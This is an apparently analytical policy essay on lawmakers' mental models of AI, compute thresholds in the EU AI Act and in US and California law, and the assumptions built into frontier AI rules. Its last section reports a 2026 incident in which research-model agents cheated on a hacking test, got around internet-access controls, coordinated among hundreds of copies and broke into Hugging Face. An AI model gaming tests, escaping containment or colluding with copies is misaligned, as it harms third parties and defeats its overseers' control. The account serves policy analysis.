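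Two Colorado laws show how much can depend on which policy area legislators assign AI to. A bill on insurers' use of AI passed in 2021 on a party-line vote, after a familiar contest between insurance associations and civil rights groups. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill. Six academics testified for it, while none had appeared the year before.

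Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates attach a new subject to whichever established policy area offers the easiest route to a majority. They add that leaving a problem vague can also be a strategy, because details give the parties something to disagree about. A crude description of AI in a bill may therefore be deliberate.

The case studies are limited to bills that became law, all of which predate ChatGPT and concern single-purpose tools. The debates over these bills show what kinds of argument legislators used about AI, but none of the debates was about training, testing or releasing a frontier model.

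Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI before legislating, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. They coded the benefits and risks in each report, then compared the risks with the AI Risk Repository, a classification compiled from the academic literature.

The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks. They discussed risks only briefly, and the risks they covered only partly matched those in the literature. They tended to treat each risk in isolation and often omitted sociotechnical problems, which arise from the interaction between a system and the people and institutions that use it. For example, a hypothetical report might list biased hiring software as a risk without considering that managers may stop checking its recommendations once they get used to it.

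Officials may know about topics their reports leave out. If a governor asks a committee how AI could help the state's economy, the committee will write mostly about benefits. The comparison also depends on what academics have chosen to study. Migineishvili and colleagues work mainly in human-computer interaction, a field with a particular interest in sociotechnical problems. They say that neither the officials' view nor the researchers' is ideal.

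A list of the risks that officials name also doesn't show how they think those risks arise. A committee could name every danger in the Repository and still believe that nothing can go wrong until a company releases its model. Another committee might leave out cyberattacks but understand that staff use a model for months before launch.

The clearest link between officials who work on AI and Herbert Simon's account of decision-making comes from North Carolina. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states. Members in the first round of interviews described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had, which led the researchers to bring Simon's idea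 of bounded rationality into their analysis.

The term is therefore the researchers' own, but the council members raised the problem themselves. This is better evidence than an outsider's guess that officials are short of time. It still comes from only five people in one state, and their subject was the state's own use of AI. One question in the study, for example, is whether a resident can find out that AI influenced a decision about her and have a mistake corrected. The council was not writing rules for the companies that train frontier models. Officials who are short of time and knowledge also don't necessarily have a false picture of AI, and those who are aware of these limits may be more careful because of them.

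### Testimony from people who work with lawmakers

Several people who advise or brief lawmakers have published their impressions of how officials picture AI. These accounts cover federal legislators and recent debates that the surveys miss, but the writers meet an unrepresentative group of officials and often have a cause or service to promote.

In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that congressional staff increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. If this is common, some AI bills begin with a wish to act, and staff have to form a picture of the technology afterwards. Hammond's organisation trains staff in AI policy, which puts him in a good position to notice gaps in their knowledge but also gives him an interest in reporting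 them.

Anton Leicht, who works at a think tank on AI policy, gives a different account in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024). He writes that advocates usually tell officials that a catastrophe is possible but may be unlikely, and that after hurried meetings and press coverage, officials remember the frightening scenario without the qualification. His example is the use of AI to develop pathogens. He thought that some decision-makers felt more urgency than the evidence at the time justified, and that they trusted the advocates less when new studies suggested limited risks.

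This resembles the experiment in Chile in which officials remembered a story better than a statistic, though it happened over months instead of minutes. But Leicht offers no interviews or before-and-after comparison. His essay also argues that safety advocates pushed for binding rules too early, and an advocate who disagreed might remember the same meetings differently.

Lawmakers' public remarks are further anecdotal evidence. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces a news report on an April 2026 congressional roundtable. One representative worried that federal employees were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third feared that an AI system might object on moral grounds and stop the American military from using lethal force. All three concerns are about what happens when people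 use a finished product.

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a remark from a House hearing that relates more directly to frontier development. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of American and Chinese AI alike that "it should not be released until we know it's safe". The remark fits a simplified picture in which AI is trained, tested and then released, but someone who knew all about internal deployment could just as naturally have said it with only thirty seconds to speak.

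### What a direct measurement would ask

None of these studies measures how officials think companies build frontier models. The closest questions are about how much officials have heard about AI and how informed they feel. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys could identify the areas in which officials feel least informed, including the technical aspects of AI, but this still wouldn't measure what officials believe about those areas. A little-noticed study, perhaps in Europe, may have asked about those beliefs more directly. Unless one is found, claims about officials' mental models of frontier AI rest on inference.

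To measure an official's picture of AI directly, a researcher could start by asking the official to explain, step by step, what happens between a company's decision to build a new model and the day the public can use it. The researcher would not offer a list of stages, because the list would give away the answer. Coders who did not know the official's name or party would then record which stages the explanation included and whether it ended on the day of release.

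Asking officials to make predictions would reveal more about how they picture AI than asking them to describe it. Suppose a law requires a company to test every model before public release. The company finishes pretraining in January, its engineers start using the model in March, and the public gets it in July. A researcher could ask officials when the model could first do serious harm without the company having broken the law. An official with a simplified picture of AI development would probably say July, if they named a date at all. Someone who knew about internal deployment would say March or earlier, since a thief could steal the weights before the engineers started using the model.

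Other questions could test other parts of the picture:

- A company releases a model in July and never changes its weights. Could the model do something in December that it could not do in July?
- Two companies start with the same pretrained model, and one of them spends a further three months on reinforcement learning. Should a regulator expect the same test results from both?
- A company publishes a model's weights and later discovers a dangerous flaw. What can it do about the copies that people have already downloaded?

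Officials should be able to answer "I don't know", and should say how sure they are of any other answer. An official who knows that she doesn't understand post-training can ask somebody who does, while one who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

The researcher would also need to ask the official what they think a pre-release testing rule leaves out. The answers would help separate mistaken beliefs from simplifications made knowingly.

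Scoring the answers would take some care, because companies use different methods and change them over time. The researcher could first put the same questions to engineers from several developers and drop any they disagreed on. The answer key would also need a date, since the correct answers could change.

Even if most officials gave wrong answers, this would not show that their mistakes had affected any law. To test that, a researcher could give half of the officials a short account of how companies use models internally, then ask all of them to choose between a rule that applies when a company releases a model and one that applies when its staff begin to use it. If the informed half chose the second rule much more often, not knowing about internal use probably affected the other half's choices. If both halves chose alike, more likely explanations for their choices would be party, cost or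 the chance of finding a majority.

Access to lawmakers need not be an obstacle. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, reports that she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in a little over half a year. The title of her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives twice that number. Politicians who agree to a meeting about the threat from AI are not typical, so a researcher would also have to approach those who decline. But a briefer could ask a few of these questions in ten minutes at the start of a meeting, before explaining anything. The questions would work better in person than online, where an official could put them to a chatbot.

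## Why do frontier AI laws single out models by training compute?

Frontier AI laws have to specify which models they cover, and most do so by training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order used 10^26, as California and New York later did. These rules work only if the models trained with the most compute tend to be the most dangerous. When officials adopted the first thresholds in 2023, researchers had good evidence for part of that assumption and much less for the rest.

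### From scaling laws to legislation

A language model's loss measures how wrong its next-token predictions are, preferably on text it has not seen before. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute on larger models and more data, and they call this regularity a scaling law. In its simplest form,

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and ten times more would lower it by another 11%. A developer can train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate how well a much more expensive model will predict text.

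Officials care about what a model can do, which is harder to forecast than its loss. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article that defends such thresholds, capabilities also rise with compute, but with occasional leaps. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such leaps to the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum shows no progress until the model gets whole sums right. Either way, the smooth fall in loss gives regulators little warning of when a model will be able to add.

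Inferring danger from capability requires more judgement. A model that is better at chemistry can help more chemists and more poisoners, but the harm it does also depends on its safeguards and who can use it.

Governments heard this reasoning from advisers. Anderljung and colleagues proposed their compute threshold in the same year as Biden's order, though that doesn't prove one led to the other. In Canada, an expert witness told MPs that computing power was the best available yardstick, though an imperfect one, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness estimated that GPT-4 had cost between $40 million and $150 million in computing alone, and argued that a company with that much money could afford an audit.

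### Counting the operations

Each FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, as JOLT Digest explains. Anyone who knows how many parameters (mostly weights) a language model has, and how many tokens it trained on, can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

During training, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to predict each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, making about six in total. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

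Later models used far more compute. Understanding AI's article *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* reported a rumour that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote as outside experts for the European Commission's science service, puts pretraining for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 at about 3.8 × 10^25.

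| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 32 |
| GPT-4 (rumoured) | 2 × 10^25 | 63 |
| Llama 3, largest version (estimated) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | 317 |

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European threshold of 10^25. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training runs at each level. He assumed that a company rented Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and got about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second from each. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He added half as much again for bugs and failed attempts, bringing the total to about $104 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million.

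Clark's method estimates compute from the chips, while the formula estimates it from the model, so they can give different figures. In the comparisons by Erben and colleagues, the figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A model that comes to 8 × 10^24 by one method might come to 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, and only the second figure is above the EU's threshold.

A total is also easy to confuse with a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*. The Murphy Institute's copy of the story has the correct unit, total operations. Biden's order did use a speed for a different purpose, requiring reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and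 a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The reason for choosing 10^26 is known mostly from secondhand accounts. According to the Associated Press story, the drafters of the American rules considered it an imperfect starting point for separating existing systems from a more powerful next generation. Understanding AI wrote the day after Biden signed the order that it knew of no released model above the threshold and expected the next generation to cross it. It also called the number arbitrary. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have exceeded GPT-4's rumoured training compute, so the drafters may simply have preferred a round power of ten, but that is a guess.

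The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Its drafters evidently thought the same amount of compute was more worrying in some fields than in others.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, also used 10^26. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, wrote to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the number was "a clear way to exclude" models that existing evidence showed could not cause critical harm. On this account, 10^26 marked the limit of what people had already tested, whether or not danger begins there.

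SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training passed 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. Clark estimated that a run of that size cost about $100 million in early 2024. As computing gets cheaper, the same run will cost less, and the cost condition would exempt models that the compute threshold was meant to cover.

The EU's negotiations are better documented. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a November 28 note to the member states' representatives, included a draft that set the threshold at 10^26 and presumed that a model had a significant impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

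Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated December 6 in its file name, lowered the threshold to 10^25, specified "cumulative" compute, and dropped the business-user presumption. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that negotiators had provisionally agreed on 10^25, and that the number of business users would become one of several criteria for case-by-case decisions. The drafters of the December text appear to have been in a hurry. They deleted the old point b and moved another clause into its place, but that clause still refers to "points a) and b)".

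Neither draft gives a reason for its threshold, but the change from 10^26 to 10^25 was probably meant to remove a contradiction. Both drafts define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. At 10^26, however, the presumption would have covered no known model, not even the most advanced at the time. Another possible explanation is that some negotiators accepted the loss of the business-user test in return for a stricter compute test.

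A Commission official gave journalists an explanation that fits the first account. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the official said the threshold was meant to capture the frontier models of the day, but also that lawmakers had not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, since GPT-4 and Gemini were the obvious frontier models. The official also insisted that nobody had written the rules with particular companies in mind, which may explain the reluctance to name any. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, covering the same briefing, emphasised that developers would work out for themselves whether they were above the threshold. Even with access to the Commission's own scientists, Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 only that the threshold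 was "likely" chosen to match the most advanced models at the time of drafting.

Outside experts disagreed about whether 10^25 was too high or too low. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought it was too high, because he knew of only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models above it. A few months later, Clark worked out that a training run of that size cost about $10 million, which many companies could pay, and so predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

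The states kept the American threshold of 10^26 even though it no longer excluded every known model, as it had in 2023. SB 53, which Wiener also sponsored, uses it, as does New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois law is modelled on both. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, reports that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model in its data to pass 10^26 in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. By the time he signed it, some companies were already above the threshold. Legislators may have intended this, or they may have copied a familiar number without checking which models it now covered.

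### How well compute predicts danger

Training compute is a good predictor of how well a model predicts text. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute clearly had lower loss. Compute also gives a fair indication of a model's average score across many tests, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

This is awkward for regulators, because many of the dangers they worry about most depend on whether a model can do a single task. They can't tell from a high average score in law, history and mathematics whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

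Some dangerous models are also small. Researchers modified MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to seek the most toxic molecules rather than avoid them. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites this example and concedes that dangerous models in some fields need so little compute that a threshold would not restrict them in practice.

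The amount of compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling. The same article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match an October 2023 model three years later with one sixteenth of the compute. A capability that once required 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

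Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the nonprofit research division of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known critique of compute thresholds in a July 2024 paper. She found "no clear scientific support" for using them as a proxy for risk, ABC News reported, and thought they were likely to fail in their current form. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that developers were getting more out of smaller models and that a widely used product could do harm while falling far below California's threshold.

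Hooker's claim is about risk, and most of the evidence for compute is about performance, so both can be correct. Her opponents would have to show that models above a threshold cause, or could cause, more serious harm than those below it. Catastrophic harms are rare or have not happened yet, so there are few cases to compare, which is a reason for caution about any measure of AI risk, including any that might replace compute.

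Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Cohere builds models that a threshold might one day cover. Anthony Aguirre, who defended the thresholds in the same news story, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047.

### Caputo's argument about pretraining

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), published just after Trump revoked Biden's order, argued that nearly every major frontier AI rule, in force or in draft, depended on the belief that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. While that was true, regulators had an easy job, because large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so only a few companies could attempt them, and scaling laws roughly predicted the results.

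Caputo thought this period might be ending. The press had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some leading researchers expected developers to run out of good training text. He cited an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens in the world, of which leading models already used around 15 trillion. Companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer and depend more on reinforcement learning and inference compute.

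Caputo expected laws based on pretraining to fail in two ways if pretraining stopped being the main route to better models. A threshold on training compute could miss a model whose capabilities came from something else. And if the leading companies stopped pulling ahead, many smaller ones could catch up, and regulators could no longer rely on watching a handful of firms.

The EU AI Act's Recital 111 counts compute from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Reinforcement learning before release easily fits that description. This weakens Caputo's first point, that "cumulative" compute would have to be read quite broadly to include the source of a reasoning model's abilities. But the rule doesn't count inference compute that customers use after release, so it covers only part of what makes a reasoning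 model strong.

Even when a rule counts post-training compute, that compute may understate how much post-training improves a model. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 on examples of good answers, one form of post-training, took only about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model, R1, on post-training, and Erben and colleagues judge that the improvement was out of proportion to the compute used. In one experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute.

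Suppose one company uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model and does little further training. Another uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 1.8 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The second company's model may well be better at planning a cyberattack, but its total is 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's presumption applies only to the first company's model.

Caputo's argument is about the assumptions in the laws, and he offers little evidence about the people who wrote them. He says European regulators had "likely" relied on there being a few leading companies they could track. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz said, less cautiously, that the thresholds reflected a mistaken belief that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. Neither man based his claim on asking the officials what they believed.

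CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, has since made a similar criticism of the European rule. It argued that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on one way of building a product, and that they could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The negotiators had cared about neutrality. The Council's note of November 2023 presented the focus on general-purpose models as technology-neutral, and the Commission official at the later briefing said that lawmakers had picked a generic term in case technical approaches changed. But the compute threshold they attached to that term depends on how developers train models.

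In July 2025, the Commission expanded the role of compute by issuing guidelines that also use it to help decide which models count as general-purpose. The indicative threshold rose from 10^22 FLOP in the working paper to 10^23 in the final version, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. Caputo had wondered whether the Act's vague definition included GPT-3. It would meet the new criteria, since it was trained with 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP and can write text.

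### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of these weaknesses. They argue that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to examine closely, and that compute is a better basis for this than the alternatives. Similarly, a clinic may take every patient's temperature because it is quick and helps staff decide whom to see first, even though a fever doesn't tell the doctor what is wrong and a patient with a broken arm may not have one.

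The strongest argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before they train a model. Benchmark scores and user numbers are available only afterwards, but a company planning a large training run must already know roughly how much compute it will buy. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before final pretraining begins whether they will cross the threshold.

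Compute is also fairly hard to dispute. Experts may disagree over whether a model is "highly capable", but they can check a compute figure by comparing the number of chips and hours used with the size of the model and its data. The company providing the chips can confirm part of the calculation without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms that could not afford the paperwork.

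The defence works only if the consequences of crossing the threshold are moderate and the law can also cover dangerous models below it. Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under Biden's order, the developer could still have built it, but would have had to report the training run and share safety test results. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. If a law instead banned every model above a threshold or ignored every model below it, it would ban some safe models or miss some dangerous ones.

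Hooker's objection still applies to this modest version, because a filter that picks out the wrong models uses up inspectors' time and may reassure people about the models it leaves out. The defenders' best answer is Erben and colleagues' conclusion that every other measure available before deployment does worse. Critics who want to abandon compute have to name another measure that officials could use when a company orders its chips.

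### What has happened since January 2025

Developments since Caputo's essay support both him and his critics. Reasoning models have become a standard product, as he expected. A separate Epoch analysis concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests, so ranking the two by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

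But a threshold just divides models into two groups, so ranking two models in the wrong order matters only if the threshold falls between them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was by then so far below the leading models that both models were very likely above it. The American threshold of 10^26 was much closer to the frontier, where such a mistake could leave the stronger model below the threshold.

The largest training runs also kept growing. After Grok-3 crossed 10^26, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would cross it by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Both projections extend past trends and could be wrong, but they suggest that covering too many models may become as much of a problem for these thresholds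 as missing dangerous ones.

The Commission noticed both problems early. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying in 2025 that many models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach the frontier with less compute. The first observation suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow, if its purpose is to pick out the most advanced models. But if the threshold is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger, the second observation suggests lowering it as algorithms improve.

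Erben and colleagues preferred the first aim and recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models. The Commission can change the threshold, and experts and some EU governments had asked for an update. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to making one.

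The headline claim that "scaling is over" was therefore also a simplification. A company can scale up pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and slower returns from one may lead it to spend more on another. According to Erben and colleagues, companies have also tended to put the savings from better algorithms into larger models. Caputo's own essay is more careful than the headline claim. He allowed that a breakthrough could revive pretraining, and he expected companies to look for new forms of scaling because scaling makes their progress predictable. An official who replaced "more compute means more danger" with "compute no longer matters" would still be oversimplifying.

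Outsiders are finding it harder to check either belief. The formula requires the number of parameters and training tokens, which the leading companies no longer publish. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had given details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. There are no reliable public estimates of training compute for the closed models of 2026, so the developers are almost the only people who know how far above the thresholds their models are.

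## What else do frontier AI laws assume about how AI is developed?

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but the rules for what developers must do, and when, rest on assumptions of their own. Four come up often: that danger begins when a company releases a model, that the danger lies in a single finished model, that AI passes down a line from developer to user, and that two countries are racing to build it. Events in 2026 tested the first three. The fourth is harder to find in the text of any law.

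### How to find an assumption

A fixed procedure helps when analysing a law, because it is easy to read into the law whatever one already suspects. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies such a procedure to five American proposals for governing AI.

They asked four questions about each proposal: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. They compared "who" with "how" to ask whether the people in the proposal exist and can use the tools it gives them. They compared "how" with "why" and "what" to ask whether those tools would achieve the aim. An assumption is anything that must be true for the answer to either question to be yes.

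SB 1047, the vetoed California bill and one of the five proposals, would have required developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. This works only if there are enough competent auditors and developers give them access. Four of the five proposals assume both, but Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found some auditors lacked independence and some audit standards had a poorly chosen scope. The yearly audits in the Illinois law will also need competent auditors with access.

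Even with this procedure, Narayanan and colleagues could not tell whether the proposals were written on the assumption that capable auditors already existed or that they would appear in time. They also left out the question of *when* to govern, because the proposals rarely put their measures in order. Where the researchers do discuss timing, they divide a model's life into development, before public release, and deployment, after it. That division has no separate stage for a model that a company's staff already use before its release, so the researchers also adopted an assumption about how AI is developed.

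### Does danger begin at release?

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by the think tank cep, Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before that point. Similarly, national authorities check AI systems such as hiring software once they are on the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Rules with this timing protect outsiders only if unreleased models can't do them serious harm.

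California's SB 53 ties some duties to deployment and others to internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Their published safety frameworks must cover internal use too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the statutory text that CounselStack reproduces, a report of a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model".

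An accident in July 2026 tested both laws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during an internal test of their hacking skills, the company's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents, copies of a model that use tools to carry out tasks, were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere.

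The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the earlier signs or understand what they meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

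Most of this account comes from the company responsible, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) offers a partial check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They also describe a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated among themselves.

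The breach is stronger evidence against the release assumption than danger before release alone would be, because these models had fewer safeguards than they would have had after release. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that the researchers had turned off the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in those products would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's judgement of its own safeguards. Even if it is right, developers will go on testing models with such classifiers turned off, because they can't find out how well a model hacks if another program keeps stopping it.

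The EU's law probably did not cover the main model. Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk, applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and this one was never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The law may have covered a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI may have had a duty to report what the model did. Either way, it is odd that a company has the fewest duties for its most dangerous model when it keeps that model to itself.

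California's law covers internal use, but the breach did not trigger it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. This is probably because too little harm resulted. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths, Fortune (2026) reports. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". To cover a similar case, the EU would have to change when its duties begin, and California would have to lower the amount of harm its law requires.

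State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. This is plausible because, according to a summary by Narayanan and colleagues, the bill required developers to report incidents that increased the *risk* of critical harm, and it restricted their own use of a dangerous model as well as its release. But critical harm meant something like mass casualties or $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in with limited loss of data fell far short of that.

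OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked for stricter rules. Goryachev, a technology writer, reports that on August 22 the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A company that has just had to pay for such measures also benefits if its competitors must pay for them. However, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the July announcement, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

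Release is still a reasonable trigger for some duties, though laws should also impose others earlier. When a model is released, millions of people gain access to it and some of them try to misuse it. Release is also public, so a regulator can see it without entering a laboratory, and a rule that starts there leaves university research alone.

### Is the risk in one finished model?

SB 53's phrase "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" makes the model the unit of regulation. A developer tests a version, reports on it, and does both again when the version changes substantially. This is enough if the tested version behaves much like the one people will use, and if many copies together behave much like a single copy.

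The Hugging Face breach involved many copies. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately. OpenAI writes that sharing discoveries and computing power let them do far more than any one of them could have alone.

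A little arithmetic shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that an agent working by itself has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way into a system. A tester who runs it a few times will almost certainly see it fail. If 700 such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (499/500)^700 ≈ 75%

and if the successful agent posts its method where the others can read it, they can all get in. These numbers are invented, but they show why a report on one agent can be accurate and still say little about the group.

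The agents that drove the breach also used an unusually large amount of computing power for reasoning, which doesn't alter a model's weights. A developer could therefore let an existing model reason for longer, and give it better tools and a way to communicate with its copies, without producing a "modified version" in the ordinary sense of the words, though California's regulators might interpret the phrase more broadly.

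The AI Act's definition of "serious incident" has a related problem. Article 3(49) defines the term as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this for AI systems built for a specific task. If hospital software misreads a scan and a patient dies, the malfunction and the harm are both fairly clear.

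Article 55 also uses the term "serious incident" for models. It requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about these incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A general-purpose model has no particular task by which to judge a failure, and people often use it through software that another company built. Its developer may have to work out whether the model, the software or the user's instructions caused the harm.

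Guidance has been slow to clarify this. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains that many words in the definition are vague or undefined. The draft guidance it describes concerns Article 73, which is about systems. The Commission published a separate reporting template for models in November 2025. A template sets out what a company should write once it has decided that it must report, but that decision is often the difficult part.

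OpenAI did file an EU incident report about another case, in which agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the definition set no obvious deadline. A better definition might separate harm that has happened from harm that nearly happened. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) recommends aligning the Act with OECD proposals, which call the first an incident and the second a hazard. An escape from a test that damaged nothing would then be classed as a hazard.

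Meyers and colleagues, writing for the think tank CERRE, also doubt that the Act's categories suit agents. The same agent might sort job applications, which is a high-risk use under the Act, and plan a holiday, which isn't. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, which makes sense when there is a right answer to compare with. But an agent that negotiates a price for its owner can do well by hiding information from the other side, and a regulator can't use an accuracy score to decide whether it should.

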